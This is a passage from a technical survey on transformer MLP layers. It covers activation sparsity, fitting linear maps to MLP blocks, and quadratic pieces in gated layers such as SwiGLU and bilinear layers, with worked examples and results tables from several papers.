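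Lomeli and colleagues cite an estimate from *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) that an 8-billion-parameter model can reach at most 40% sparsity before losing 1% of its quality. Training for sparsity allows much more. With a penalty on large activations, the 2026 conversion method reached 89% sparsity in a 5.8-billion-parameter model, with a loss only 0.5% higher than without conversion.

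None of these results makes the MLP piecewise linear. Thresholding leaves the surviving neurons on SiLU's curve and adds jumps, because an output of 0.15 drops to zero when it falls below the threshold. R-S+ has no jumps, but its active neurons are still curved. High sparsity means that few neurons determine the output, and those few may be the ones that are far from linear.

### Training with ReLU from the start

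Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that ReLU is nearly as good as the smooth activations. If it were just as good, developers could train with it from the start and avoid conversion. Their four versions of OPT 1.3B, each trained on 100 billion tokens, performed very similarly, and they expect slightly longer training to close any gap. The small differences between ungated layers in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* also support this view.

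Later results are less favourable. In *ReLU² Wins* (2024), plain ReLU lagged throughout the training of 1.3-billion-parameter models, while ReGLU and squared ReLU ended close to SwiGLU. *Sparsing Law* (2024) found that ReLU and SiLU models perform comparably, and that ReLU models become sparser with more training data while SiLU models become less sparse.

The 2025 experiments in *Stochastic activations* are especially useful because they separate the two halves of the curve. All of these models have gated MLPs, and the last two columns give the loss on held-out text:

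| Negative pre-activations | Positive pre-activations | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | SiLU | 2.122 | 1.974 |
| SiLU | ReLU | 2.124 | 1.980 |
| ReLU | SiLU | 2.151 | 2.033 |
| ReLU | ReLU | 2.161 | 2.043 |

Straightening the positive half barely reduces quality, while removing the negative half accounts for most of the gap. Lomeli and colleagues suggest that ReLU hinders learning because its slope is zero for negative inputs. If so, SiLU's advantage comes mainly from letting "off" neurons keep learning, and the smooth bend above zero hardly affects quality. Their models trained with random activations also support this explanation. After switching to ReLU for only the last 5% of training, the best of them reached 2.138 and 1.992, well ahead of the models that used ReLU throughout.

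Differences of this size matter to developers. *Training nGPT* reports about 1% lower loss with SwiGLU than with squared ReLU, equates this to 20% to 25% faster pretraining, and finds that the gap grew with more computation. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower, so the net advantage was 15% to 20%.

Developers who want sparsity still have good reasons to use ReLU-type activations. *BitSparse* (2026) measured 92.7% zeros in Nemotron-H-8B, an NVIDIA model with squared ReLU, and the share hardly varied between batches of text. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) also reports natural sparsity above 90% for squared ReLU.

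Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models with ReLU gates and a mild penalty on large activations. Their sparse 2-billion-parameter model averaged 48.8% on seven tasks, compared with 49.1% for the non-sparse version. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each token activated, on average, fewer than 30 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer. The number varied a lot, and words that carried much of a passage's meaning, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", activated the most.

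### Exact regions or only exact boundaries

The linear structure that a conversion restores depends on the type of layer. Falcon's MLPs are plain, so after the swap each one has exact linear regions as a function of its own input, and the matrix formula for a fixed on/off pattern applies again. Since 94% of the activations are zero, only about 6% of the neurons contribute to the affine map for a typical token.

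In Llama, the swap turns each MLP into a ReGLU layer, so it restores the exact boundaries but leaves the MLP quadratic between them. The other replacements differ in similar ways:

| MLP layer | Boundaries | Between the boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, with ReLU | exact kinks | affine |
| Plain, with squared ReLU | exact, but without a kink | quadratic |
| Gated, with ReLU | exact kinks | quadratic |
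| Gated, with R-S+ | exact kinks | curved, not polynomial |
| Gated, with small SiLU outputs set to zero | exact jumps | curved, not polynomial |

Adding a ReLU to the value branch as well, known as dReLU, does not restore exact linear regions. It adds more boundaries, but each active neuron still multiplies two linear functions. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) found that dReLU barely increases sparsity either, because a zero gate already makes the product zero.

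Very sparse gated models can have few enough active terms to inspect one by one, even though the MLP's output isn't affine. For a typical token in Cetin and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, that output is a sum of fewer than 30 products.

These regions and boundaries are all in the MLP's input space. The second stage of Mirzadeh and colleagues' conversion adds ReLUs after normalization but leaves the normalization and the softmax in attention unchanged. Even the fully converted Falcon therefore has no exact linear regions as a function of its input token vectors.

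## Fitting a single linear map to a whole MLP block

Replacing GELU with ReLU gives a plain MLP exact linear regions, but those regions may not differ much from one another. If all the regions that real text reaches had nearly the same affine map, one map would describe the whole block, whether or not the block has exact regions. To test this, researchers fit a single affine map to the inputs and outputs of a trained MLP and measure how much of the output it fails to predict.

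### The best affine map

The procedure is to run text through the model and record the MLP's input x and output y at every token. One then finds the matrix A and offset c for which Ax + c has the smallest total squared error. Linear recoverability is the share of the output's variance that this map explains on text left out of the fit:

R² = 1 − Σ‖y − (Ax + c)‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

where ȳ is the mean output. A score of 1 means that the map reproduces the block exactly, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than a constant.

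Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, defined this measure and stressed the importance of calculating the map exactly. The solution is A = C_yx C_xx⁻¹ and c = ȳ − A x̄, where C_xx is the covariance matrix of the inputs, C_yx is the covariance matrix between outputs and inputs, and x̄ and ȳ are the mean input and output. Gradient descent should reach the same answer, but it learns very slowly along directions in which the inputs hardly vary. In GPT-2, the largest input variance is about 30 million times the smallest. After 3,000 training steps, a map for one early block explained only 25% of the variance, while the exact solution explained 95%. The trained map would have needed about 50,000 steps to match it.

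The best affine map has a simple relation to linear regions if the inputs follow a normal distribution. In that case, the covariance between a neuron's output φ(a) and any input equals the covariance between a and that input, multiplied by the neuron's average slope. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, use this to calculate the map directly from the weights:

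A = W_out D̄ W

where D̄ is a diagonal matrix of average slopes. A ReLU neuron's average slope is the share of inputs for which it is on. The matrix A is therefore the average of the regions' matrices, weighted by how often inputs fall in each region. For GELU, it is the average of the tangent maps.

In the two-neuron ReLU example, suppose x1 and x2 are independent and standard normal. The four regions have gradients (−1, −2), (1, 0), (−2, −2) and (0, 0), and their weighted average is about (0.02, −0.48). A single map with this average gradient explains only 36% of the output's variance, although the network has just four regions and is exactly affine in each. Linear recoverability therefore measures how much the local maps differ across the data, and it can be low or high whether or not exact regions exist.

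How well a linear map fits also depends very little on whether the activation is smooth. With a standard normal pre-activation, a single ReLU neuron scores 0.73 and a single GELU neuron scores 0.72. A layer of either kind with random output weights would score about the same. A ReLU neuron that is on for only 2% of inputs scores 0.08, so a block whose neurons are rarely on can be much less linear than a random one.

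### Every block of three small models

Whipp measured all 12 MLPs in each of three models. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160m use GELU, and llama-160m uses SwiGLU:

| Block | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
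| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function, but different blocks are nearly linear in each. Block 1 scores 0.95 in one and 0.45 in the other, and block 8 scores 0.22 and 0.82 respectively. The activation function therefore doesn't determine the score. Whipp goes further and concludes that linear recoverability is learned rather than set by the architecture. That is plausible, but Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel while GPT-2 runs them in sequence, so architecture could also explain the difference. Training the same architecture several times would be a better test.

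In the SwiGLU model, MLP blocks 0, 3 and 11 are nearly linear, and the others score between 0.37 and 0.59. The model's average, 0.59, is close to GPT-2's 0.57, even though every hidden unit in a SwiGLU layer multiplies two functions of the input.

The profiles hardly depend on the text. Whipp repeated the fits on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.95 to 0.99. Individual scores are less certain. GPT-2's block 10 scored 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 with more tokens, and 0.43 under cross-validation.

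An older measurement on BERT gave similar values. In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) fitted a linear map to each MLP on almost 900,000 tokens, and the maps left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained.

### High scores from a single direction

R² adds up the variance of all 768 output coordinates, so a few coordinates with very large values can dominate it. GPT-2's block 2 may therefore be less linear than its score of 0.996 suggests. If one direction held 99% of the variance and the map predicted only that direction, the score would still be 0.99.

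Whipp checked for this by scoring each output coordinate separately and taking the median, and by finding the effective rank, the smallest number of output directions a linear map needs to reach 90% of the full map's score. In GPT-2's block 2, the median coordinate scored only 0.16 and the effective rank was 1. The map predicts one very large direction well and most of the others badly. Pythia's block 0 has a lower overall score, 0.92, but its median coordinate scored 0.89 and its effective rank was 376, so a linear map fits it well across many more directions.

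Directions with little variance can matter a great deal to the model. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected GPT-2's residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 onto the eight directions with the most variance. These held about 95% of the variance, but perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441.

### What the linear map leaves out

The part of the output that the affine map misses might be fairly simple, such as a few products of input features. Whipp tested this by keeping the best affine map fixed and adding a bilinear term with 16 products, each of two linear functions of the input. The median gain in R² across the 36 blocks was below 0.01, and the largest was 0.13. The gain did not correlate with how much the affine map left unexplained.

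However, the probe used only sixteen products, while each MLP in llama-160m computes 3,072 products of a gate and a value, so the probe could miss nearly everything even if the remainder were entirely quadratic. Whipp therefore describes the remainder as "higher-order or distributed" and limits the negative result to this kind of probe. Belrose and Rigg approximated a small ReLU network trained on MNIST with a full quadratic, which contains every product of two inputs. The quadratic explained over 95% of the output's variance on synthetic data resembling MNIST. That network is much simpler than a language model's MLP, but the contrast shows how much the number of products could matter.

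Whipp replaced whole MLPs with GELU networks a quarter of their size. In GPT-2's block 10, the smaller network reached an R² of only 0.77, compared with 0.74 for the affine map. This suggests that the part of the MLP's output the affine map misses is spread over many neurons.

Some interpretability tools now model the linear part of an MLP separately. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes skip transcoders, which approximate an MLP with an affine map plus a set of sparse features, so that the features don't have to reproduce the linear part.

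### Swapping one block at a time

Whipp also replaced the MLP with each affine map in the running model. Replacing block 1's MLP raised GPT-2's perplexity on this text by 1.1, from 64.3, and Pythia-160m's by 63. These increases fit the blocks' scores of 0.95 and 0.45, but other blocks don't follow the pattern. In llama-160m, block 0 scored 0.96, but replacing its MLP raised perplexity from 41 to about 117. GPT-2's block 0 scored 0.79, but the replacement added only 2.6. Adding the 16 products to llama-160m's block 0 reduced the increase from 76 points to 43, although R² rose by only 0.002. Evidently the later blocks are very sensitive to some small errors.

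Balogh ran the same kind of swap on six models in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*. He fitted each map on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and replaced one MLP at a time. He tested all or nearly all layers in both GPT-2 models and Pythia-2.8B, and five or six layers in each of the others:

| Model | Cheapest layer | Rise in perplexity | Most expensive layer | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
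| GPT-2 Medium | 8 | 1.6% | 23 | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 5 | 0.38% | 31 | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 8.6% | 2 | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 12 | 3.1% | 6 | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 | 7.4% | 2 | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 10 | 1.9% | 0 | 513.2% |

Replacing an MLP block in the middle of a network with a linear map usually raises perplexity only slightly, but replacing one of a few blocks, often near the start, raises it a lot. The only model in both studies is Pythia-160m. The results agree well for block 2, where Balogh's 117.9% increase is about 53 points of perplexity and Whipp found 56. For block 0, Balogh's figure comes to about 8 points and Whipp's is 52. The two studies used different amounts of text and slightly different fitting methods, but neither paper explains a gap this large.

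Balogh's and Whipp's results also differ on which models are more linear. Balogh concludes that GPT-2's MLPs are more linear than Pythia's because attention has already done much of the processing before the MLP runs. By Whipp's measure, Pythia-160m is more linear, with an average R² of 0.79 against 0.57 for GPT-2 Small. Balogh's GPT-2 models are larger, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But the performance losses Balogh measures may reflect both how linear each model's MLPs are and how sensitive the rest of the model is to errors.

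If replacing an MLP with a linear map barely hurts the model, the reason may also be that the MLP adds little to the residual stream, as Balogh acknowledges. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) found in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* that linear maps from one layer's residual stream to the next scored about 0.99 in many models. The score fell considerably when they subtracted the incoming stream to isolate what the block had added. If a block adds a vector a tenth as long as the stream and at right angles to it, copying the input scores about 0.99, however nonlinear the block is.

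Comparing the swap with simply deleting the block would separate the two explanations, but neither Whipp nor Balogh reports this. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, make the comparison for whole blocks, including attention. They removed or linearized four of the 32 blocks and averaged accuracy over eight tasks:

| Model | Original | Four blocks deleted | Four blocks linearized |
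|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2% | 65.5% | 66.1% |

In Llama, the linear maps recovered about half of the accuracy lost by deletion, but in Mistral they recovered only about an eighth. The two methods use different rules to choose blocks, so some of the gap between them may come from which blocks were chosen.

### Choosing the map token by token

Balogh also tried using the linear map only for tokens that don't need the full MLP. His smallest gate is a logistic classifier with 1,025 parameters for GPT-2 Medium, one weight per input coordinate plus an offset. As in his work on binary routing, its predictions are only slightly better than chance. It could still send 25% to 56% of tokens through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1% in GPT-2 models, because the linear map barely raises the loss for most tokens. In layer 12 of GPT-2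 Medium, the median rise in loss was 0.003, but for one token in twenty it was more than 0.45. Gating improved perplexity in four of 23 layers, by at most 0.10%. Since Balogh chose the best of several gates for each layer, gains this small could be due to chance.

He then looked for simple rules about which tokens need the MLP. On one set of Wikipedia articles, he listed 221 tokens for which the linear map raised the loss by more than 0.05 on average. He could retest 149 of them on other Wikipedia articles, where only 47 still met the threshold and 40 did better with the linear map. The correlation between the old and new averages was 0.041. On fiction from the LAMBADA dataset, it was −0.062.

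Lists like this clearly don't transfer. But some averages came from as few as ten occurrences, and with such a skewed distribution, many tokens probably made the list by chance. Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinearity depends entirely on context, but his gate results don't fully support this. In layer 12, a gate that saw only the token's embedding ranked pairs of tokens correctly 56.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a gate that saw only the context and 57.9% for a gate that saw both. The embedding and the context seem to carry much the same weak signal.

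The clustering test bears more directly on linear regions. Balogh took the MLP inputs of 15,000 tokens at layers 1, 12 and 23 of GPT-2 Medium, reduced them to 50 dimensions, and divided them into 20 clusters per layer. If the linear map worked well in some parts of the input space and badly in others, some clusters should have had consistently low or high losses from the swap. None did, because in every cluster the spread of losses across tokens was much larger than the distance of their average from zero.

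This result is evidence against a few large, easily found regions where the overall linear map is good enough. It provides little evidence about smaller regions with their own maps, because twenty clusters are very coarse and the 50 dimensions kept only 37% of the variance at layer 12. The test also used the same affine map in every cluster, whereas a ReLU network would have a different map in each region. Fitting a separate map to each cluster and checking it on new tokens would be more informative.

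### Several blocks and larger models

Replacing several MLPs at once is much harder. When Balogh linearized layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium together, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 17.9%. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, it was 10.2% below the original model's. But fine-tuning the original model lowered perplexity by 14.8%, while the fully linearized version reached only a 13.5% reduction even with further training. This weakens Balogh's interpretation of the 10.2% drop as a sign that the nonlinear MLPs had been harmful. A version that mixed the linear maps with the original MLPs did better than both, lowering perplexity by 17.3%.

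The linearized model also did much worse on LAMBADA, where its perplexity was 38.6% higher than the original model's. Balogh attributes this to fine-tuning on Wikipedia, but the increase was already 36.7% before fine-tuning, so the linear maps, which he had fitted to Wikipedia text, must have caused most of it. This is compatible with Whipp's stable scores, because Whipp fitted new maps for each kind of text, and a block can be equally linear on two kinds of text but need a different map for each.

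The evidence on larger models is less complete. Whipp tried two blocks of TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses SwiGLU, and found scores of only 0.04 to 0.07. In one block, the median output coordinate scored −0.21, worse than a constant, which is a sign of too little data. Each output needs 2,049 coefficients, and with about 12,000 training tokens, a fit to pure noise would score about −0.2. The true scores could be considerably higher, so Whipp is right to call the result "directional only".

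In Mistral 7B, Salfati fitted linear maps to what each whole block adds, and R² rose from 0.17 in the first block to 0.93 in the last. Replacing the last block with its linear map raised perplexity by 1.71 from a baseline of 11.3, which was less than the 3.05 increase from skipping only that block's MLP. Replacing five blocks one after another raised it by 151, because each replacement changed the inputs to the blocks after it. Salfati also reports an R² of about 0.95 for every block of GPT-2, far from Whipp's uneven profile. Salfati's fits include attention, and they cover only the output directions that hold 95% of the variance, so 0.95 is roughly the highest score they could reach.

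*Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced every GELU in Falcon-7B with a fitted straight line, which makes every MLP affine. Accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 75% to zero. Two or three lines per neuron would follow the curve much better, but with r lines for each of h neurons, a layer has up to r^h regions, each with its own affine map, which is far too many to store.

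Hu and colleagues replace GELU with one line per neuron over the neuron's most common range of pre-activations and keep the original GELU outside it. About 65% of a neuron's pre-activations fall within a fifth of its total range. They call this highly skewed, but it is close to what a normal distribution would give. In a normally distributed sample of 20,000 tokens, 65% of the values would fall within about 23% of the range. The method still works fairly well. With 70% of the MLP parameters compressed, Falcon-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 6.6 to 7.3, and with 80% it rose to 13.4. The set of neurons outside their usual range changes from token to token, so a kind of on/off pattern again determines which affine map applies.

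## SwiGLU and bilinear layers, where the pieces are quadratic

Falcon's MLPs have no gate branch, so fixing which linear piece of the activation each neuron is on makes the whole layer affine. In the SwiGLU layers of most current language models, each neuron outputs φ(a)·u, where a is its pre-activation on the gate branch and u is its value on the other branch, both linear functions of the same input. Making φ piecewise linear, as in the converted Llama, still leaves quadratic pieces, because wherever φ(a) is a nonzero linear function of a, the output multiplies two linear functions of the input.

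### Sharpening the gate

The two pre-activations of the running example can serve as the two branches of a single gated neuron. The gate is a1 = x1 and the value is a2 = x1 + x2 − 1, so the output is y = φ(a1)·a2. At the input (2, 0.5), a1 is 2 and a2 is 1.5, so ReGLU gives 2 × 1.5 = 3 and SwiGLU gives 1.762 × 1.5 ≈ 2.64.

To sharpen the SwiGLU gate, replace SiLU with Swish, a·σ(βa), and let β grow. For negative a1, the output shrinks to zero. For positive a1, the sigmoid approaches 1, the gate branch approaches a1 itself, and the output approaches

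x1(x1 + x2 − 1) = x1² + x1x2 − x1

This is ReGLU. Its boundary at x1 = 0 is exact, but the piece to the right of the boundary is curved.

The original GLU has a different limit. Its gate branch is σ(a1) without the extra factor a1, so it levels off at 1, and a very steep GLU either passes the value branch through unchanged or blocks it. Both pieces are then affine, but the output jumps between them. A bilinear layer has no activation function and therefore no boundary:

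| Layer | Output for x1 > 0 | Output for x1 < 0 | At x1 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLU with a very steep gate | x1 + x2 − 1 | 0 | jumps by x2 − 1 |
| ReGLU | x1² + x1x2 − x1 | 0 | continuous, but the slope changes by x2 − 1 |
| Bilinear | x1² + x1x2 − x1 | x1² + x1x2 − x1 | no boundary |

SwiGLU lies between the last two rows. At β = 0, Swish is a/2, so the layer is a bilinear layer scaled by one half. Raising β from zero to infinity turns one quadratic piece into many, but the layer is never piecewise linear.

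For a whole ReGLU layer, let D be the diagonal matrix of gate switches. As long as the gate pattern stays the same, the layer computes

W_out D [(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)]

and every output coordinate is a quadratic polynomial in x. Only the gates create boundaries. The value branch can change sign in the middle of a region without leaving any kink. Squared ReLU is the special case in which the gate and value weights are equal.

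A gated neuron also has its curvature in a different place from a plain GELU neuron. A GELU neuron is almost exactly linear once its pre-activation is above 3, so its tangent map is accurate far from the boundary. Inside a ReGLU region, the error of one neuron's tangent map is Δa1·Δa2, the product of the changes in the two branches, at any distance from the boundary. Relative to the output, the error is the product of the two relative changes, so it is small when both branches are large compared with their changes.

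If the inputs a and u to a SwiGLU neuron are independent and standard normal, the best affine map explains only 12% of the variance of its output, SiLU(a)·u, while the best quadratic, u·(0.21 + 0.5a), explains 82%. For a plain GELU neuron, the best affine map explains 72%. Trained layers may behave differently. Whipp's affine fits to llama-160m, which uses SwiGLU, averaged 0.59, but real inputs are far from normal, and a few large output directions can raise that score.

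### A possible reason why gating helps

Shazeer had no explanation for the success of gated layers. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, proposes that they succeed because their pieces are quadratic. Suppose a network with one input approximates a smooth curve using pieces of width h. A straight segment can match the curve's height and slope but not its curvature, so its error shrinks as h². A parabola can match the curvature too, so its error shrinks as h³. Since the number of pieces grows with the number of parameters P, the error of a ReLU MLP should fall as 1/P² and that of a ReGLU layer as 1/P³. On a one-dimensional test curve, Queiruga measured exponents of 2.18 for the ReLU MLP and 3.12 for the ReGLU layer.

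The advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows. On a dataset of aerofoil measurements with five inputs, the exponents were 0.25 and 0.39, and on California house prices, with eight inputs, both were 0.09. Queiruga expects the exponent to be inversely proportional to the number of inputs. For an MLP with 768 inputs, this would give about 0.003 against 0.004, a negligible advantage, unless the activations vary along only a few dimensions. Still, the explanation fits the finding in *ReLU² Wins* that squared ReLU, which has quadratic pieces but no separate value branch, kept up with SwiGLU better than plain ReLU did.

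Some evidence also suggests that the gate need not keep growing. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* trained models of 9 million and 30 million parameters with a gate that peaks at a pre-activation of about 0.88 and then declines, so the output no longer grows quadratically. The results were within about 0.1% of SwiGLU's, slightly better at one size and slightly worse at the other. These models are too small to show whether the same holds at the size of Llama.

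### Which factor to freeze

In a plain smooth neuron, the frozen map holds the gate at its current value and leaves the pre-activation free. A SwiGLU neuron has three factors, σ(a1)·a1·a2. Holding the sigmoid alone leaves a product of two linear functions, so to get a linear map we have to hold one more factor. We can hold the rest of the gate branch and keep a2 free, or hold the value branch and keep a1 free. The tangent map follows from the product rule:

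∇y = φ′(a1)·a2·∇a1 + φ(a1)·∇a2

All three maps give the right output at (2, 0.5). The last two columns compare their predictions with the true output after x1 rises from 2 to 2.3:

| Map at (2, 0.5) | x1 | x2 | Offset | Predicted y at (2.3, 0.5) | True y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGLU, gate branch frozen | 2 | 2 | −2 | 3.600 | 4.140 |
| ReGLU, value branch frozen | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.450 | 4.140 |
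| ReGLU, tangent | 3.5 | 2 | −5 | 4.050 | 4.140 |
| SwiGLU, gate branch frozen | 1.762 | 1.762 | −1.762 | 3.171 | 3.763 |
| SwiGLU, value branch and sigmoid frozen | 1.321 | 0 | 0 | 3.039 | 3.763 |
| SwiGLU, tangent | 3.398 | 1.762 | −5.034 | 3.662 | 3.763 |

For ReGLU, the coefficients of the two frozen maps add up to those of the tangent map. Each frozen map leaves out the part that the other keeps, so both fall well short when moving x1 changes both branches.

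The two frozen maps also divide the output of 3 differently between the inputs. With the gate branch frozen, x1 contributes 4, x2 contributes 1 and the offset subtracts 2. With the value branch frozen, x1 contributes all 3 and x2 contributes nothing. Both sets of contributions add up to the correct output, so checking the sum can't show which is better. Once a ReLU gate is on, the two branches have the same role in the formula, so the name "gate" is no reason to freeze that branch rather than the other. Averaging the two maps treats the branches equally and here gives 1.75x1 + x2 − 1, which has half the tangent map's coefficients and an offset that keeps the output at 3.

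The choice probably matters in trained models. Shabalin and Piotrowski approximate the gradient of a strongly active neuron as u times the gate weights plus a times the value weights, as in the ReGLU rows of the table. They found that the direction such a neuron effectively responds to lies mostly along its gate weights. If so, a map that freezes the gate branch discards most of the neuron's response to a small input change.

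### Four sign combinations

A plain ReLU neuron is either on or off. A gated neuron has two signs to keep track of, which makes four cases. These inputs put the running example in each of them, with a1 at 2 or −2 and a2 at 1.5 or −1.5:

| Gate a1 | Value a2 | Input | ReGLU | SwiGLU | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | (2, 0.5) | 3 | 2.642 | 3 |
| positive | negative | (2, −2.5) | −3 | −2.642 | −3 |
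| negative | positive | (−2, 4.5) | 0 | −0.358 | −3 |
| negative | negative | (−2, 1.5) | 0 | 0.358 | 3 |

In the first two rows, the gate has the same state but the neuron pushes the residual stream in opposite directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strong activations fall into only these two groups. The two groups can serve unrelated purposes. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron whose largest positive activations come from text about negative and positive signs, such as code that compares two differences. Its largest negative activations come from phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". Its gate weights respond to both "negative" and "until", and the value branch determines the sign. A gate code in the style of the polytope lens would put both kinds of text on the same side of this neuron's boundary.

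The last two rows show the effect of a slightly negative gate. SiLU dips to −0.28 at most, so the neuron passes on a weakened copy of the value branch with its sign reversed. In a plain neuron, the dip contributes at most 0.28 times the output weights, but a gated neuron multiplies it by the value branch, so a large value can make the contribution substantial.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron that seems to rely on negative gate values. Neuron 9634, in the last layer of the open SwiGLU model OLMo-7B, affects how likely the model is to predict "again". A later tool, *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), sorts a neuron's activations on about 20 million tokens by the signs of the gate and the value. For this neuron, the gate is positive and the value negative 67.7% of the time, and the next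 word is then often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Both are negative only 17.3% of the time, but this case explains the neuron's weights. Its largest activations here come where "again" is already a likely next word, for example after "once", and the neuron makes "again" more likely still. With a ReLU gate, the neuron would contribute nothing in this case.

The 2025 paper describes the same neuron with a positive value branch and the opposite output direction. The two descriptions are equivalent because flipping the signs of both the value and output weights doesn't change what the neuron computes. The sign of the value is therefore partly a matter of convention, unlike the sign of the gate. Gerstner and Schütze chose case studies that were easy to interpret, and they did not remove the neuron to measure the effect on the model's predictions.

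*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) gives broader evidence by studying "Wasserstein" neurons, whose pre-activations are least normally distributed. Reversing the sign of SiLU's negative outputs in the top 2% of them raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, and did more damage than setting the same neurons' positive outputs to zero. The neurons would hardly ever produce these reversed outputs in normal use, so the test exaggerates the importance of the sign, but small negative gate values clearly matter. This fits the collapse of Qwen3-1.7B when Lomeli and colleagues removed SiLU's negative half.

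### What the two branches read

Gerstner and Schütze also compared the weight vectors of every MLP neuron in 12 gated models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. The gate and value weights of most neurons are nearly at right angles, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found in the models they surveyed. So most neurons combine two directions of the residual stream, and few resemble squared ReLU, where the two directions coincide.

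Two perpendicular directions can still represent one concept. If the gate's weight vector is (1, 0) and the value branch's is (0, 1), both have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1), and the neuron is strongly positive only where both coordinates are positive. That region is a quarter of the plane, while a single ReLU neuron would cover half. Gerstner and Schütze call this "double checking" and think it explains why perpendicular weights are so common. This is plausible, but random vectors in several thousand dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the angle alone is weak evidence for it.

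They then compared each neuron's output weights with the directions it reads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the absolute cosine similarity with one of those directions exceeds 0.5 for a quarter of all neurons, and for up to half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons strengthen the direction their value branch reads, but only when a gate reading a different direction is open. In the last few layers of all 12 models, the balance shifts towards neurons that weaken the direction they read. An earlier analysis of GPT-2, which has plain GELU neurons, found the weakening neurons mostly in early layers. Findings about individual neurons in GPT-2 may therefore not carry over to gated models, even setting aside the shape of the activation function.

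### A bilinear layer as a set of matrices

If the pieces are quadratic anyway, one option is to drop the boundaries. A bilinear layer, W_out[(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)], has no regions, and a single quadratic formula describes it for every input. Multiplying out gives, for output coordinate k,

y_k = Σ_ij B_kij x_i x_j, where B_kij = Σ_h (W_out)_kh G_hi U_hj

B is a third-order tensor, a block of numbers with three indices, one for the output and two for the inputs. Each entry measures how strongly the product of two inputs affects one output. For a layer with 768 inputs and outputs, B has about 450 million entries, though the three weight matrices determine all of them.

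To study one output direction r, such as the direction that raises the score of a particular word, add up the slices of B with weights r_k. This gives a single matrix Q, with r·y = xᵀQx. Since x_i x_j equals x_j x_i, only the symmetric part of Q has any effect, so we can replace Q with the average of itself and its transpose. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_i and perpendicular eigenvectors v_i, and in terms of these

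r·y = Σ_i λ_i (v_i·x)²

Each term now depends on one direction of the input, with no products between different directions.

The running example is small enough to do by hand. Without an activation function, y = x1(x1 + x2 − 1). Writing z for x2 − 1 absorbs the constant and leaves y = x1² + x1z. The symmetric matrix Q has rows (1, ½) and (½, 0), because the two off-diagonal entries share the coefficient of x1z. Its eigenvalues solve

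λ² − λ − ¼ = 0

so they are (1 ± √2)/2, or about 1.207 and −0.207. The eigenvectors are (0.924, 0.383) and (0.383, −0.924), and the output becomes

y = 1.207(0.924x1 + 0.383z)² − 0.207(0.383x1 − 0.924z)²

At (2, 0.5), where z = −0.5, the two terms are 3.312 and −0.312, which add up to 3.

A single bilinear neuron has one positive and one negative eigenvalue unless its gate and value weights are parallel. If the weights are perpendicular, the two eigenvalues have equal size, and the product is a difference of two squares. A full layer adds thousands of such pairs, and its matrices are easy to interpret only if a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest.

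With the symmetric matrix, it also doesn't matter which factor we freeze. Both factors in λ(v·x)² are the same, so freezing either one at the current input x₀ gives the same linear map, x₀ᵀQx. In the example, its coefficients are 1.75 and 1, the averages of those in the two frozen ReGLU maps.

### Eigenvectors in trained models

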